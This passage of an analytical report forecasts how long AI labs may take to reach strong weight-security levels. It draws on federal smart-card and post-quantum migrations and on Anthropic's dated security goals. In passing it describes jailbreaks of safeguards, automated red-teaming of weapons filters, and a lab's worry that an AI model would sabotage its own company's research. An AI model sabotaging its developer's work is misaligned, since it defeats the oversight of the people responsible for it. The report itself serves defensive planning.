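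These were small personal tasks, and the evidence for large projects is thinner. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) says that reference-class forecasting has "proven more accurate than conventional forecasting". Yet it also says its authors were still developing what they believed was the first practical use of the method in planning. In 2006, Flyvbjerg reported that none of the several hundred transport forecasts under review had used it. At that stage nobody could have compared its record on real projects with that of ordinary forecasts. Several governments have since adopted the method, but that is not evidence of its accuracy.

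The case for applying forecasts from past projects to a lab's security plan is therefore mostly indirect. Inside-view plans have long tended to be too optimistic, and a correction based on past outcomes should remove much of that bias if the new project resembles the old ones. The correction is more reliable for a group of projects than for a single one, since individual projects can do much better than their class. Flyvbjerg and Budzier describe a bank in Dubai that replaced its core systems with a schedule overrun of only 7%, even though a merger doubled the size of the project. Its managers divided the work into separate modules and resisted changes to the system's requirements. A lab could divide its work into modules more easily than it could resist changes to its requirements, because its attackers keep improving.

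Using the forecast badly could also delay a project. Flyvbjerg warns that builders tend to spend a budget reserve because it is there, and engineers may treat spare time the same way. If the lab in the example told its staff that the deadline was April 2030 instead of January 2029, they might use all the extra months and still run late. The lab would do better to keep January 2029 as the team's target and use April 2030 to decide when its models need the protection.

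## How long large security migrations have taken

A lab moving to SL4 has to change how people access the weights while those people keep training models. Past security migrations are a closer match for this work than IT projects in general, because they replace something that thousands of people already use, whereas many IT projects add something new. Attackers can also exploit the old system until the last user has moved. However, far fewer security migrations have good public records.

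The best-documented case is the US government's move from passwords to smart cards, which a presidential directive known as HSPD-12 ordered in August 2004. In April 2015, only 42% of civilian users logged in with a card or something equally strong. By the end of July, 72% did. Any explanation of how long such work takes has to account for both the slow progress over the first decade and the rapid rise between April and July 2015.

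### Ten cases and their dates

The first seven rows of the table are parts of the smart-card programme, so they are not independent of each other. The table lists them separately because they finished years apart, even though they followed from the same order and six of them had the same deadline. The last two rows are migrations still in progress.

| Case | Start | First deadline | Finished, or latest known state | Overrun ratio | Left undone |
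|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the smart-card standard | Aug 2004 | 27 Feb 2005 | 25 Feb 2005 | 1.0 | Supplementary guidance, product tests |
| Background checks at the National Archives | Aug 2004 | Oct 2008 | Oct 2008 | 1.0 | None reported |
| Issuing cards at the National Archives | Aug 2004 | Oct 2008 | Mar 2010 | 1.3 | Logging in with the cards |
| Issuing cards at eight agencies | Aug 2004 | Oct 2008 | Unfinished in Mar 2011 | At least 1.6 | Some contractors and temporary staff |
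| Network log-in at civilian agencies | Aug 2004 | Oct 2008 | 81% of users in Nov 2015 | At least 2.7 | The other 19%, and many applications |
| Network log-in at the National Archives | Aug 2004 | Oct 2008 | Expected Dec 2016 | 3.0, if the estimate held | Cards for some remaining groups |
| Log-in to major applications at the Office of Personnel Management | Aug 2004 | Oct 2008 | 2 of 46 in fiscal 2016 | At least 2.7 | 44 applications |
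| "Cybersecurity sprint" | June 2015 | 30 days | 14 agencies met the 75% goal, 10 missed it | Not computable | 28% of civilian users |
| Post-quantum cryptography in US agencies | 2022 | 2035 | In progress; some deadlines now 2030 and 2031 | None yet | Most of the work |
| Chrome's cut-off for one type of certificate key | 3 Dec 2026 | 15 Mar 2027 | In progress | None yet | Quantum-resistant certificates |

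The smart-card ratios are measured from the directive of August 2004, but the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, did not set the agencies' deadlines until August 2005. Measuring from then raises the ratio for issuing cards at the National Archives from 1.3 to 1.4, and the minimum for network log-in at civilian agencies from 2.7 to 3.2, because the planned time is a year shorter and the delay is the same. The higher figures are the right ones for a forecast that starts from the date a lab publishes its schedule.

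For unfinished work, the table gives the time elapsed by the last known date divided by the time planned, so these ratios are minimums. Leaving out the unfinished cases would make the record look much better than it was, since only two of the six parts due in October 2008 have a confirmed completion date.

### Smart cards: a four-year plan that took more than a decade

A thief on another continent can log in with a stolen password. A smart card makes remote logins by a thief much harder because it holds a secret key on a chip. The employee puts the card into a reader and types a PIN, and the computer checks that the card can decrypt a message encrypted for that key. HSPD-12 called for a standard smart card for everyone who entered federal buildings or used federal computers.

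GAO's *Personal ID Verification* (2011), an audit of eight agencies, covers the programme's first seven years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had six months to write the standard and published it two days early. OMB then set four deadlines, each on 27 October. Agencies had to begin identity checks on new staff by the 2005 deadline and begin issuing cards by the 2006 deadline. Staff with up to 15 years' service had to have and use cards by the 2007 deadline, and everyone else by the 2008 deadline.

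In February 2006 GAO reported that agencies had little time for testing, uncertain funding and incomplete guidance. Laboratories had to test each product against the standard, and another federal agency then had to test whether it worked with other products. OMB issued its guidance on buying approved products on 30 June 2006, less than four months before agencies had to start issuing cards.

No agency met the October 2007 goal, according to a summary of an earlier GAO audit in FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. OMB responded by asking agencies either to confirm their plans or to send new dates, so an agency that expected to be late could replace the deadline with its own.

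#### Counting cards instead of log-ins

OMB also measured the wrong thing. From March 2007 it made agencies publish how many background checks they had completed and how many cards they had issued, but not how many people used a card to log in. Agencies improved what OMB counted, and by December 2010 most of the federal workforce had a card. But nine months later none of the eight agencies had fully introduced card log-in.

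GAO rated agencies' progress as "substantial" on background checks and cards, "fair" on using the cards' electronic features to open doors, "limited" on using them to log in to computers, and "minimal" on accepting cards from other agencies. Agencies made the least progress where the cards had to work with the most existing systems. For example, they generally used the cards at headquarters, but most had not equipped their main field offices to use them.

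A shared federal service shows the same split. By April 2011 it had issued cards to more than 591,000 people for 90 agencies and installed over 385 enrolment stations, but it did not help agencies connect the cards to their own doors and computers. One supplier could issue cards for many agencies because the job is much the same everywhere, but each agency had to set up its own computers to use them.

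The causes GAO identified were mostly ordinary. Agencies did not make logging in with the cards a priority, and officials said they lacked money. Some agencies had trouble getting cards to staff in remote places or keeping track of contractors. Several had no procedure for people without a card, which is enough to prevent an agency from switching passwords off. As long as any group needs passwords, attackers can keep stealing them.

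Most of the delay at the National Archives came before installation began. NARA's own *PIV Credentials Report* says the agency finished issuing the cards it had planned in March 2010. It ran a log-in pilot for a few users in 2014, began installing card readers across the agency in 2015, and finished in early March 2016. The installation took 14 months at most, but it started nearly five years after the cards were ready. The ratio of 3.0 therefore mainly measures how long an organisation can put off a job that nobody forces it to start, rather than how slowly engineers work once they begin.

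It is also somewhat unclear what the 2008 deadline required. OMB told agencies to make staff "use" their cards. On a lenient reading, showing a card to a guard counted as use, so an agency could have met the deadline without changing any computers. OMB did not explicitly require agencies to use the cards' electronic features for both buildings and computers until February 2011. The log-in ratios in the table are based on the strict reading, that the 2008 deadline already covered computers, because the directive's purpose was to secure information systems as well as buildings.

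A lab could make the same mistake by counting the chips with sealed memory it has bought or the staff it has vetted. A better measure is the share of all access to the weights that must go through the new controls because the old route is closed.

### What the 2015 sprint achieved

In June 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps the records of federal employees, disclosed that intruders had stolen data on millions of people. OMB launched a 30-day "cybersecurity sprint" that month. It told agencies to fix critical flaws immediately, cut the number of people with administrative access, and greatly speed up the adoption of smart cards or an equally strong login method.

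The White House's *Strengthening & Enhancing Federal Cybersecurity for the 21st Century* reports that strong log-in at civilian agencies rose from 42% to 72% of all users, and from 33% to nearly 75% of privileged users, whose accounts can change the systems themselves. Thirteen of the largest agencies reached nearly 95% for privileged users.

These gains cover a longer period than the sprint's name suggests, because they are measured from the previous quarterly figures. FCW's *After the cyber sprint* (2015) dates them from April to July, so some agencies may have improved before the sprint began. Even spread over the full three months, the gain came to about ten percentage points a month. The share of civilian users with strong log-in had barely moved before that, and stood at 41% in fiscal 2014.

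Progress then slowed. OMB later told Congress that the figure was 81% by 16 November, a gain of nine points in about four months. At that pace, the remaining 19% would have taken roughly eight more months, until about July 2016. The National Archives did not expect to finish until December.

Agencies could move this fast largely because much of the slow work was already done. NIST had written the standard a decade earlier, and most staff had held cards for years. Many agencies still had to install readers, change settings and require staff to use the cards, but they did not have to design a card or run background checks on a whole workforce. The SL5 Task Force's plan for a final six-month move relies on similar preparation. The sprint supports that plan, but it involved a much simpler change than SL5 would.

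#### The work left over

Agencies moved at different speeds after a crisis that affected the whole government. CIO Dive reports that 14 major civilian agencies beat the 75% goal for strong log-in and ten missed it. The Department of the Interior and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission made significant progress, while NASA and the Department of Labor fell short. All four were in GAO's 2011 audit, so they had worked under the same directive and sprint.

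OPM had the strongest reason to hurry, and it made a lot of progress in requiring cards for its network. But FedScoop reports that in fiscal 2016 only two of its 46 major applications fully met the rule for two-factor log-in, which requires two kinds of proof, such as a card and a PIN. An employee might therefore have used a card to get onto the network and then only a password to open a system containing personal records.

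Early in that fiscal year, which began in October 2015, OPM also closed a loophole that let people reach its network without a card by connecting a device OPM had not issued. Until then, a high rate of card use was weak evidence that the network would resist an intruder, who would choose the route that needed no card. A lab would have the same problem if it strictly limited its main connections but forgot a smaller one.

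### The move to post-quantum cryptography

The post-quantum migration is much larger and still under way. When a browser connects to a bank, public-key cryptography lets the two computers agree on a secret key and lets the browser check that it has reached the real bank. Most systems use RSA or elliptic-curve methods for this, and a large enough quantum computer could break both. NIST has published replacement standards, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, which prove who sent something.

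No such quantum computer exists yet, but spies can record encrypted data now and decrypt it later. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher quoted in Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, said this is a real problem for data that must stay secret for a long time, and less of one for a brief log-in. Recorded data, like stolen model weights, cannot be taken back, so a migration finished in 2031 will not protect secrets recorded in 2028.

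#### Deadlines that have moved earlier

The first government-wide US target, set in 2022, was 2035. On 22 June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting earlier dates for the most important systems. The Hacker News (2026) reports these as 31 December 2030 for agreeing on keys and 31 December 2031 for digital signatures.

News reports disagree about the deadline for the remaining systems. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, says the order moved the deadline for the whole federal transition from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, say agencies still have until 2035 to finish, and that the earlier dates cover only high-value assets and high-impact systems. Matishak and Martin are more likely to be right, because the White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), also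 applies the 2030 and 2031 dates only to high-value assets.

| Date | What should happen |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods |
| 15 March 2027 | Chrome stops trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys |
| 31 December 2027 | The US government completes a pilot migration |
| 2029 | Google completes its own migration |
| 31 December 2030 | US agencies' most important systems use the new methods to agree on keys |
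| 31 December 2031 | The same systems use the new methods for signatures |
| 2035 | US agencies finish the rest |

NIST issued a roadmap to help organisations plan their use of the post-quantum encryption standards only in October 2026 (Dille, 2026, *NIST issues roadmap for transition to post-quantum encryption standards*). That left agencies 50 months until the end of 2030, the same length of time HSPD-12 originally allowed for smart cards.

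Moving a deadline makes the overrun ratio harder to interpret. The end of 2030 is 54 months after the June 2026 order. If that work overran by as much as issuing smart cards did at the eight agencies, it would finish in the second half of 2033 at the earliest. The ratio would be about 1.6 measured against the 2026 order, yet the same systems would be about two years early against the 2022 target. Labs change their security targets too, so a forecaster should record the first date and any later one, and say which one a ratio uses.

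#### The warnings of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) urged the owners and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their migration immediately. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". In a joint statement, the NSA and two other US bodies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". None of the three named the affected systems.

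Days earlier, Anthropic had published research that weakened the mathematical basis of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, though not enough to break either in practice. Matishak and Martin could not tell whether the NSA's warning referred to this work. They note that the agency mentioned several companies and did not change its recommendation of the two standards. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who instead told readers to assume the problem affected anything that used RSA or elliptic curves.

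British officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery but saw no immediate threat. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption but still advise moving quickly.

Eight large companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, backed the government the same day. Their statement, published as Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), urges organisations to migrate "as soon as possible" and promises help. It is evidence that the companies think the matter urgent, but it sets no date, so forecasters cannot use it to measure a delay.

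The research on ML-KEM and ML-DSA also suggests that these new standards may themselves need replacing. An organisation that builds one method permanently into its equipment could finish migrating in 2030 and have to start again. Chris Hickman of Keyfactor, a security supplier, told Otto that organisations should aim to know where they use cryptography and be able to replace it without disrupting their business. Suppliers gain from urgent advice, but this recommendation is sound. Following it may add work at the start of a migration but make a second one much shorter.

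#### Chrome's 102-day deadline

On 3 December Google set a much firmer date. According to its *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys, a type of elliptic-curve key, on 15 March 2027. Certificate authorities are companies that use their keys to sign the certificates with which websites prove their identity. A visitor to an affected site will see a full-page warning.

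That gives site owners 102 days, compared with four years for smart cards and 13 years for the first post-quantum target. But the task is far smaller. The owner of an affected site has to get a new certificate from an authority with a different type of key and install it. Many sites don't need to do anything, since the rule applies to the authority's key, not the site's. Cyber Security News Report's *Chrome will distrust P-256 CA keys on March 15, 2027* (2026) notes, for example, that Let's Encrypt, a large authority, already uses longer elliptic-curve keys.

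Meeting the deadline will not make a site quantum-resistant, because the replacement may still use RSA or a longer elliptic-curve key. Google says the full move also needs a new form of certificate, which it hopes authorities will offer very early in 2027. It encourages site owners to change their own keys and adopt a quantum-resistant way of agreeing on session keys, but the March cut-off requires neither. If nearly every site complies by 15 March, that will show how well a browser can enforce a narrow change, but it will be much weaker evidence of whether agencies can replace old cryptography in thousands of systems by 2030.

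### Why some migrations go faster

People commonly attribute fast migrations to a single owner, a hard cut-off that someone else enforces, a recent breach, or having few old systems to preserve. The cases above support some of these explanations better than others, and they suggest that preparation matters at least as much.

**One owner.** NIST alone wrote the smart-card standard and met its deadline, while dozens of agencies had to introduce the cards and most were late. This fits the idea that having one owner speeds up the work, but writing a document is also easier than changing a computer network. The National Archives is a better test, because it alone was responsible for its staff and network, and it still expected to take until December 2016. A single owner seems to help only if the owner treats the work as urgent. A lab's chief executive can order a company-wide change more easily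 than OMB could order one across the government. But a lab that rents its computers depends on cloud companies for part of the work, and labs can't control when chip makers deliver.

**A hard cut-off.** OMB's dates carried little penalty, and agencies missed them. In 2011 OMB tried a stronger rule that required agencies, from the start of the next fiscal year, to upgrade existing log-in and door systems before spending on other activities. The written rule was not enough, as most civilian users still had no strong log-in in April 2015. Chrome's cut-off is different because site owners who are late automatically lose visitors. It will not be clear until March whether this works, and Google could still postpone the cut-off.

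No one can do this to a lab at present. The law Amodei favours would come closest, as it would delay training until matching safeguards were in place. It would be harder to enforce, because an inspector cannot check SL4 instantly, as a browser can check the type of key in a certificate.

**A recent breach.** The sprint followed the OPM disclosure and produced the fastest progress in the record. The breach probably made more agencies act at once, but it was not the only cause. Staff already had cards, and OMB set a numerical goal and then published each agency's results. Some agencies had also moved fast without a government-wide emergency. During fiscal 2014, the Department of Commerce went from 30% to 88% of users with strong log-in, and the Environmental Protection Agency went from none to 69%.

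This is the least useful way for a lab to speed up a migration, because better security cannot recover a stolen model. A near miss, such as the Hacktron break-in at OpenAI, could create some of the same urgency without the loss of a model. Labs had several near misses in 2026.

**Few old systems.** This explanation fits the evidence best. Agencies did well on cards, which they could issue without changing their computers, and badly on log-in, which required changes to many existing systems. OPM secured its network long before its applications. In its December advice, the NSA likewise tells organisations to list where they use the old cryptography and decide what to do about equipment they cannot update. It warns that buying the wrong equipment now could mean costly replacement later.

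Labs are young companies and have less old equipment than a federal department. Anthropic's staff already sign in with physical security keys, so it has completed the change that took agencies more than a decade. But labs also build new systems quickly, and each new training cluster or research tool can open another path to the weights. SL4 requires a hardware limit on every outside connection, so a lab, like OPM with its 46 applications, has to secure many separate points, which is harder than securing the main login.

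The fast cases all depend on earlier preparation. In 2015 agencies already had cards to switch on, and in 2027 most site owners will be able to choose from certificates that already exist. Urgency achieved less where parts were missing. The National Archives, for example, did not finish installing its readers until eight months after the sprint. A 30-day sprint cannot make up for chips a lab has not ordered, but the lab can prepare for SL4 by ordering suitable equipment and listing every route to the weights before it needs to restrict those routes.

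### What the ratios imply for a lab's plan

The lab in the previous section planned to start on 1 January 2027 and reach SL4 in 24 months. If it overran by the same ratio as the National Archives did in issuing cards, it would finish in early September 2029. The ratio for issuing cards at the eight agencies gives early 2030 at the earliest, and the ratio for network log-in at civilian agencies gives late May 2032 at the earliest.

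These dates fall within the range for public-sector IT projects. On the curve used for those projects, about half have a ratio above 1.3, a third above 1.6, and one in ten above 2.7. Smart-card log-in was therefore unusually bad but still possible by the standards of government IT, and it would be a mistake to treat its ratio as typical of security migrations.

That mistake is easy to make because of how these cases became known. Auditors return to programmes that run late, and GAO examined the smart cards in 2006, 2008 and 2011. A migration that finished on time would have left fewer public records. The sprint is famous because the White House had good news to announce. Both cases are extremes, so they provide little evidence about how long migrations in between take.

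The class also lacks migrations that technology companies ran on their own systems, which are the projects most like a lab's. A larger class should include Google's BeyondCorp, which replaced trust in the office network with checks on each user and device, and Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative. Company programmes might show lower ratios than federal ones because companies have more control over staff and spending. But companies usually write the public accounts of their own migrations, and they can decide afterwards what counts as success.

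Nearly all the completion figures measure compliance, meaning how many people had a card or logged in with one. They don't measure how many attacks failed as a result. SL4 is a stricter test because it depends on which attackers would fail. If agencies had needed to pass such a test, their ratios would have been higher.

Given these weaknesses, a lab's forecast should still start from the general IT figures and use the security cases to adjust for particular kinds of work. If the lab has already bought and tested the equipment and only has to make people use it, most of the change could plausibly take a few months, with the rest taking longer. If it has to find and change every existing route to the weights, the public-sector curve is the safer choice, even for a private company.

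The adjustment can be large. Suppose the lab's 24-month plan consists of 18 months of preparation followed by six months of switching staff over, and that preparation usually takes 1.6 times as long as planned. If the preparation overruns by that much and the switch takes six months, the lab finishes after about 35 months, in late 2029. If the lab instead finishes the preparation on time but waits two years to start the switch, which is less time than agencies waited with their smart cards, it finishes after 48 months, in January 2031, and is exposed for over a year longer than in the first case.

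## How the labs have met their own security deadlines

AI companies differ from federal agencies in many ways, so their own past targets are worth examining, even though there are few. Nearly all the targets below are Anthropic's. Until 2025 Anthropic promised to have stronger security by the time its models needed it. In 2026 it also began publishing calendar dates for some of the work, along with a log of changes to those dates.

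### ASL-3, a deadline with no date

Anthropic (2023) made its first promise of this kind on 19 September 2023, in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It promised that before training a model that required ASL-3, it would make the weights so hard to steal that non-state attackers would probably fail and states could succeed only at significant expense. Anthropic set no completion date, but it predicted that the requirements might start to matter "in the next year or two" and would take a lot of effort and planning to meet.

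Eight months later, about 8% of Anthropic's staff were doing security-related work, according to its *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), and the company expected that share to grow. It ranked the compromise of an insider's device as the top threat, so it concentrated on requiring a second person to approve access to the weights and on making that access expire.

The share of staff working on security fell instead. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) puts it at 5.2% in May 2025, near the bottom of the 5–10% the company thought ASL-3 would require. The number of security staff may still have risen if the rest of the company grew faster.

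Anthropic announced ASL-3 protection for its new model, Claude Opus 4, on 22 May 2025, as Crouse (2025) reports in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. The company had not established that the model had passed the threshold for helping novices make weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. The announcement came 20 months after the original promise. Both that timing and the decision to act before confirming that the model had passed the threshold look good.

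Anthropic had added more than 100 controls, but the work was not complete. It called its limits on outgoing data "preliminary" and was still reducing the number of exceptions and bypasses. Judging by the launch date also favours Anthropic, because the weights existed before then.

In 2023 Anthropic also committed to defining tests for ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model, but by the launch it had abandoned the general commitment to define each level's tests in advance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which took effect 52 days before the launch, did describe capability thresholds that would require ASL-4, but Anthropic left the details of ASL-4 protection for a later update.

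### The change eight days before activation

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May, eight days before the launch. It covers the same outside attackers as version 2.1 but changes a footnote about employees.

| | Version 2.1 (31 March 2025) | Version 2.2 (14 May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Insider risk that ASL-3 must reduce | "Most insider risk" | "Basic" risk, from people without access to systems that process the weights |
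| Insiders it leaves out | Highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control | Anyone with lasting access to those systems or able to request temporary access, and all insiders under a state's control |

Both versions list employees among the people ASL-3 should stop, but version 2.2 excludes the employees best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic calls this a "minor revision". How minor it was depends on how many employees could request access, which the policy does not say.

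Anthropic gave a separate explanation for the change at each threshold. For weapons, it was mainly worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past the safeguards, were more likely to lead to this than theft, and that few employees would be capable of theft. For a model that could do a junior researcher's job, it was mainly worried that the AI itself would sabotage the company's work.

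The argument about weapons is reasonable unless a thief publishes the stolen copy. The argument about research is weaker, because a rival could use the copy privately. ASL-3 also had to be good enough for every model up to the next threshold, which was a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

Leaving out these employees could also weaken protection against outsiders, because a criminal group might take over a researcher's account. The group would still have to get a second person's approval.

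Anthropic may have met the old standard and decided it was unnecessary, or it may have found that it could not meet it in time. The public record fits both explanations. Anthropic was on time under version 2.2 but may still be late under version 2.1, since its August 2026 risk report, which covers events up to 15 July, continued to exclude insiders with access to the weights. If Opus 4 was past the threshold, and if "most insider risk" included those people, the gap had lasted almost 14 months by that date.

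Anthropic had once before relaxed a requirement after missing it, on a smaller scale. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of model tests three days later than its three-month schedule allowed. It then extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed tests. The longer interval may well have improved the tests, but it also made the next deadline easier to meet.

### The 2026 roadmap

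When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. Anthropic (2026) hopes publishing the goals will push its departments to work together. It says it will try not to weaken a goal just because the company cannot achieve it.

The table combines the current roadmap with Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of earlier versions. Each ratio compares the days a goal took with the days Anthropic first allowed for it.

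| Goal | Kind | Set | First target | Outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three extreme-security projects | Security | 19 Feb | 1 Apr | Two under way by 2 Apr | At most 1.02 |
| Extreme-security prototype, Phase 1 | Security | 2 Apr | 15 May | 30 Sept, without matching physical controls | 4.2 |
| Prototype that checks which model produced an output | Security | 2 Apr | 30 Sept | 30 Sept | 1.0 |
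| Broad hardening | Security | By 5 May | 1 July 2027 | In progress | None yet |
| Central records of all critical AI development | Several areas | By 5 May | 1 Jan 2027 | In progress | None yet |
| Automated red-teaming | Safeguards | 19 Feb | 1 Jan 2027 | 6 Oct | 0.72 |
| Automated investigation of attacks | Safeguards | By 5 May | 1 Jan 2027 | In progress | None yet |
| Report on keeping customer data | Safeguards | 19 Feb | 1 Apr | 29 Mar | 0.93 |
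| Policy proposals | Policy | 19 Feb | 1 July | Done by 8 July | At most 1.05 |
| Following Claude's constitution | Alignment | 19 Feb | 1 Oct | Partly done; retired 19 Oct | None |

#### The prototype that slipped

The extreme-security prototype is the goal most relevant to SL4 and SL5. Anthropic wanted to simulate, on a very small scale, how its staff would work on isolated networks with similarly strict physical security. It allowed 43 days for Phase 1, which was only a list of the necessary components and a first analysis of costs and timelines. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic moved the date to 30 September, extending the phase to 181 days.

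Anthropic said the reason was a change of priorities, not a technical problem. It thought the same resources would do more for safety at that point if used for broad hardening. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), hardening took priority over other work, including research where necessary, from early April. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before going back to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

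In October Anthropic judged that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the prototype goal. It had listed the controls it needed and started to introduce them in its real systems. It had also gone beyond Phase 1 by running work in prototype environments to see how much productivity would suffer. But it had not focused on matching physical controls, because it again gave priority to other work. Secure buildings are among the slowest parts of SL5 to put in place, so a prototype without them is a poor guide to how long the full move to SL5 would take.

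The ratio of 4.2 depends on which promise we count from. In February Anthropic had said that each project should answer its main questions within six months of starting. The September date falls just inside that period, so counting from that promise gives a ratio of about 1. Counting from the revised plan in May also gives 1. It is best to count from the first date given for the specific piece of work, because otherwise a lab could erase any delay by issuing a new plan. Even then, the dates need checking, because the roadmap showed 15 September by mistake for a time, and anyone who relied on that date would have counted a second delay that never happened.

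#### Isolated networks

When Anthropic postponed Phase 1 in May, it was sceptical about isolated networks. It based this view on early discussions and hoped Phase 1 would lead to a firmer one. In October it announced its plan to run some finished models in isolation soon, but it did not say whether it still doubted that it could isolate the rest of its work within one to two years.

The October roadmap has no separate goal for isolation, and "in the near future" is not a date anyone can check. The work most relevant to SL5 has therefore become harder to track, even though it seems to be going better.

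#### The goal that finished early

Anthropic wanted to automate red-teaming, which means attacking your own defences to find their weaknesses. Its goal was a system that could find jailbreaks for its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of people it rewards for finding them. Anthropic was only moderately confident of succeeding, but it finished 87 days early. In 24 comparisons, the system beat the best human entry 23 times and matched it once. It took one to two days, while the human contests had taken weeks to months.

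This shows that AI can greatly speed up some defensive work. But the goal concerned misuse by customers, not theft of the weights. The task was also entirely software, so it is weak evidence that AI can speed up construction, background checks or chip design.

#### What is still due

Broad hardening is the most important open goal for protecting the weights. Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. By August 2026 it had set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and had cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights. In October it added work on the physical security of data centres and on platform security, because it was building more of its own data centres, but it kept the same deadline. If Anthropic misses it, outsiders may struggle to tell how much of the delay came from the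 extra work.

The goal also isn't tied to a RAND level, so Anthropic could meet it and still fall short of SL4. The date may be too late as well. Anthropic says in the roadmap that its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027", and that it expects to have met most of its goals by then.

The next results should come sooner. The central records of AI development are due on 1 January 2027, and Anthropic plans to decide that month whether its security is good enough to resume pretraining.

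### Why other labs are harder to judge

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks tie security to capability, as ASL-3 did. To judge whether a lab kept such a promise on time, an outsider needs to know both when its models reached the capability and when the security was in place. OpenAI took at most 11 days in August to require its strictest safeguards for Astra, though moving research to more isolated systems took longer. OpenAI had not set a deadline in advance, so there is no planned duration to compare with.

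Dated security promises from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI would be especially valuable for a forecast. Anthropic's goals share managers and compete for the same staff, so ten of them provide less evidence than ten goals from different companies would.

A lab that publishes deadlines risks being seen to miss them, which other labs avoid. Outsiders know about the 4.2 ratio only because Anthropic set a date, announced the change and kept the old version online. If another lab's private plan had slipped by two years, outsiders might never have known. This record therefore doesn't show that Anthropic is less punctual than its rivals. If critics treat every missed date as a scandal, labs may promise things "soon" instead of giving dates.

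### How much weight the record can bear

Six goals in the table have a ratio. The median ratio is about 1 and the average is about 1.5, or just under 1 without the prototype. Only three of the six are security goals, and one of those slipped badly. Even if those three were independent and typical of the lab's security projects, the 95% confidence interval for the share that slip badly would run from 1% to 91%.

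The finished goals also took unusually little time. None took longer than 229 days, and most produced reports or prototypes. The roadmap began in February 2026, so any goal that takes more than ten months is still open.

Short plans can easily produce extreme ratios. Phase 1 finished 138 days late. If the lab in the earlier examples, which plans to reach SL4 on 1 January 2029, were also 138 days late, it would finish in May 2029 and its ratio would be only 1.19. Multiplying its 24-month plan by 4.2 would put SL4 in 2035, and multiplying it by the red-teaming ratio of 0.72 would put SL4 in June 2028, but neither date is a sensible forecast.

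Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has met its goals. The red-teaming goal had a countable result, but "broadly achieved" and "a strong majority" leave the company a lot of discretion. The public roadmap omits some details, partly to avoid helping attackers. Full-time staff, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can read the full version, which makes a false claim riskier for the company, but outsiders still cannot check the company's claims against it.

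The reasons for the delays are more informative than the ratios. When urgent hardening competed with preparation for isolated networks, Anthropic chose hardening, and it later put other work ahead of physical controls. Those may have been good decisions, since the hardening protected existing models. But if a lab keeps putting urgent work first, it will start its long-lead items late. A forecaster should therefore keep using the general IT figures for the size of an overrun, and allow extra time if the people preparing for SL4 or SL5 can be moved to more urgent work.

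## When the capability thresholds will be reached

By December 2026, companies were treating two of the four main thresholds as crossed. Automated AI research, the threshold that matters most for SL4, is close enough for informed people to disagree about whether Anthropic already has a model that has crossed it.

| Threshold | Position in December 2026 | Likely capability date |
|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Anthropic acts as though its models have crossed it | Between May 2025 and April 2026 |
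| Novel biological or chemical weapons | Anthropic had not concluded by August that its models had crossed it | Unknown |
| Cyberattack | OpenAI classes its Astra model as Critical | By August 2026 |
| Automated AI research | Anthropic declared it met on the basis of future models | Disputed |

### Biological weapons

In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for known weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the published test results for Claude Mythos Preview, lists the threshold as "likely crossed" by that model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. In August, according to a summary on Webull, Anthropic went further than it had in 2025 and said it was now acting as though its models had crossed the threshold.

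According to the notes, Mythos Preview gives specific advice that saves even experts a lot of time. This is only indirect evidence, because the threshold concerns people with basic training, and an expert can use advice that a novice would get wrong in the laboratory. The capability date could therefore be later than the one in the table. Known cases of misuse don't help much either. Anthropic (2026) reported in September that it had disrupted misuse in seven areas, including biology, since December 2025, but all but one of the cases involved models weaker than the Mythos class.

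To reach the threshold for novel weapons, a model would have to be able to replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. In August, Anthropic stopped short of saying that its models could do this. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, in a passage dated February 2026, lists the ability among advances to watch for "in the next few months", so the company already thought it might be near. Mowshowitz worries that the July wording covers only the replacement of scarce experts. A model could make novel weapons easier to develop in some other way without crossing the threshold.

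Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for this threshold too, so a lab whose model reaches it before the automated research threshold will need SL4 earlier than forecasts of automated research imply.

### Cyberattack

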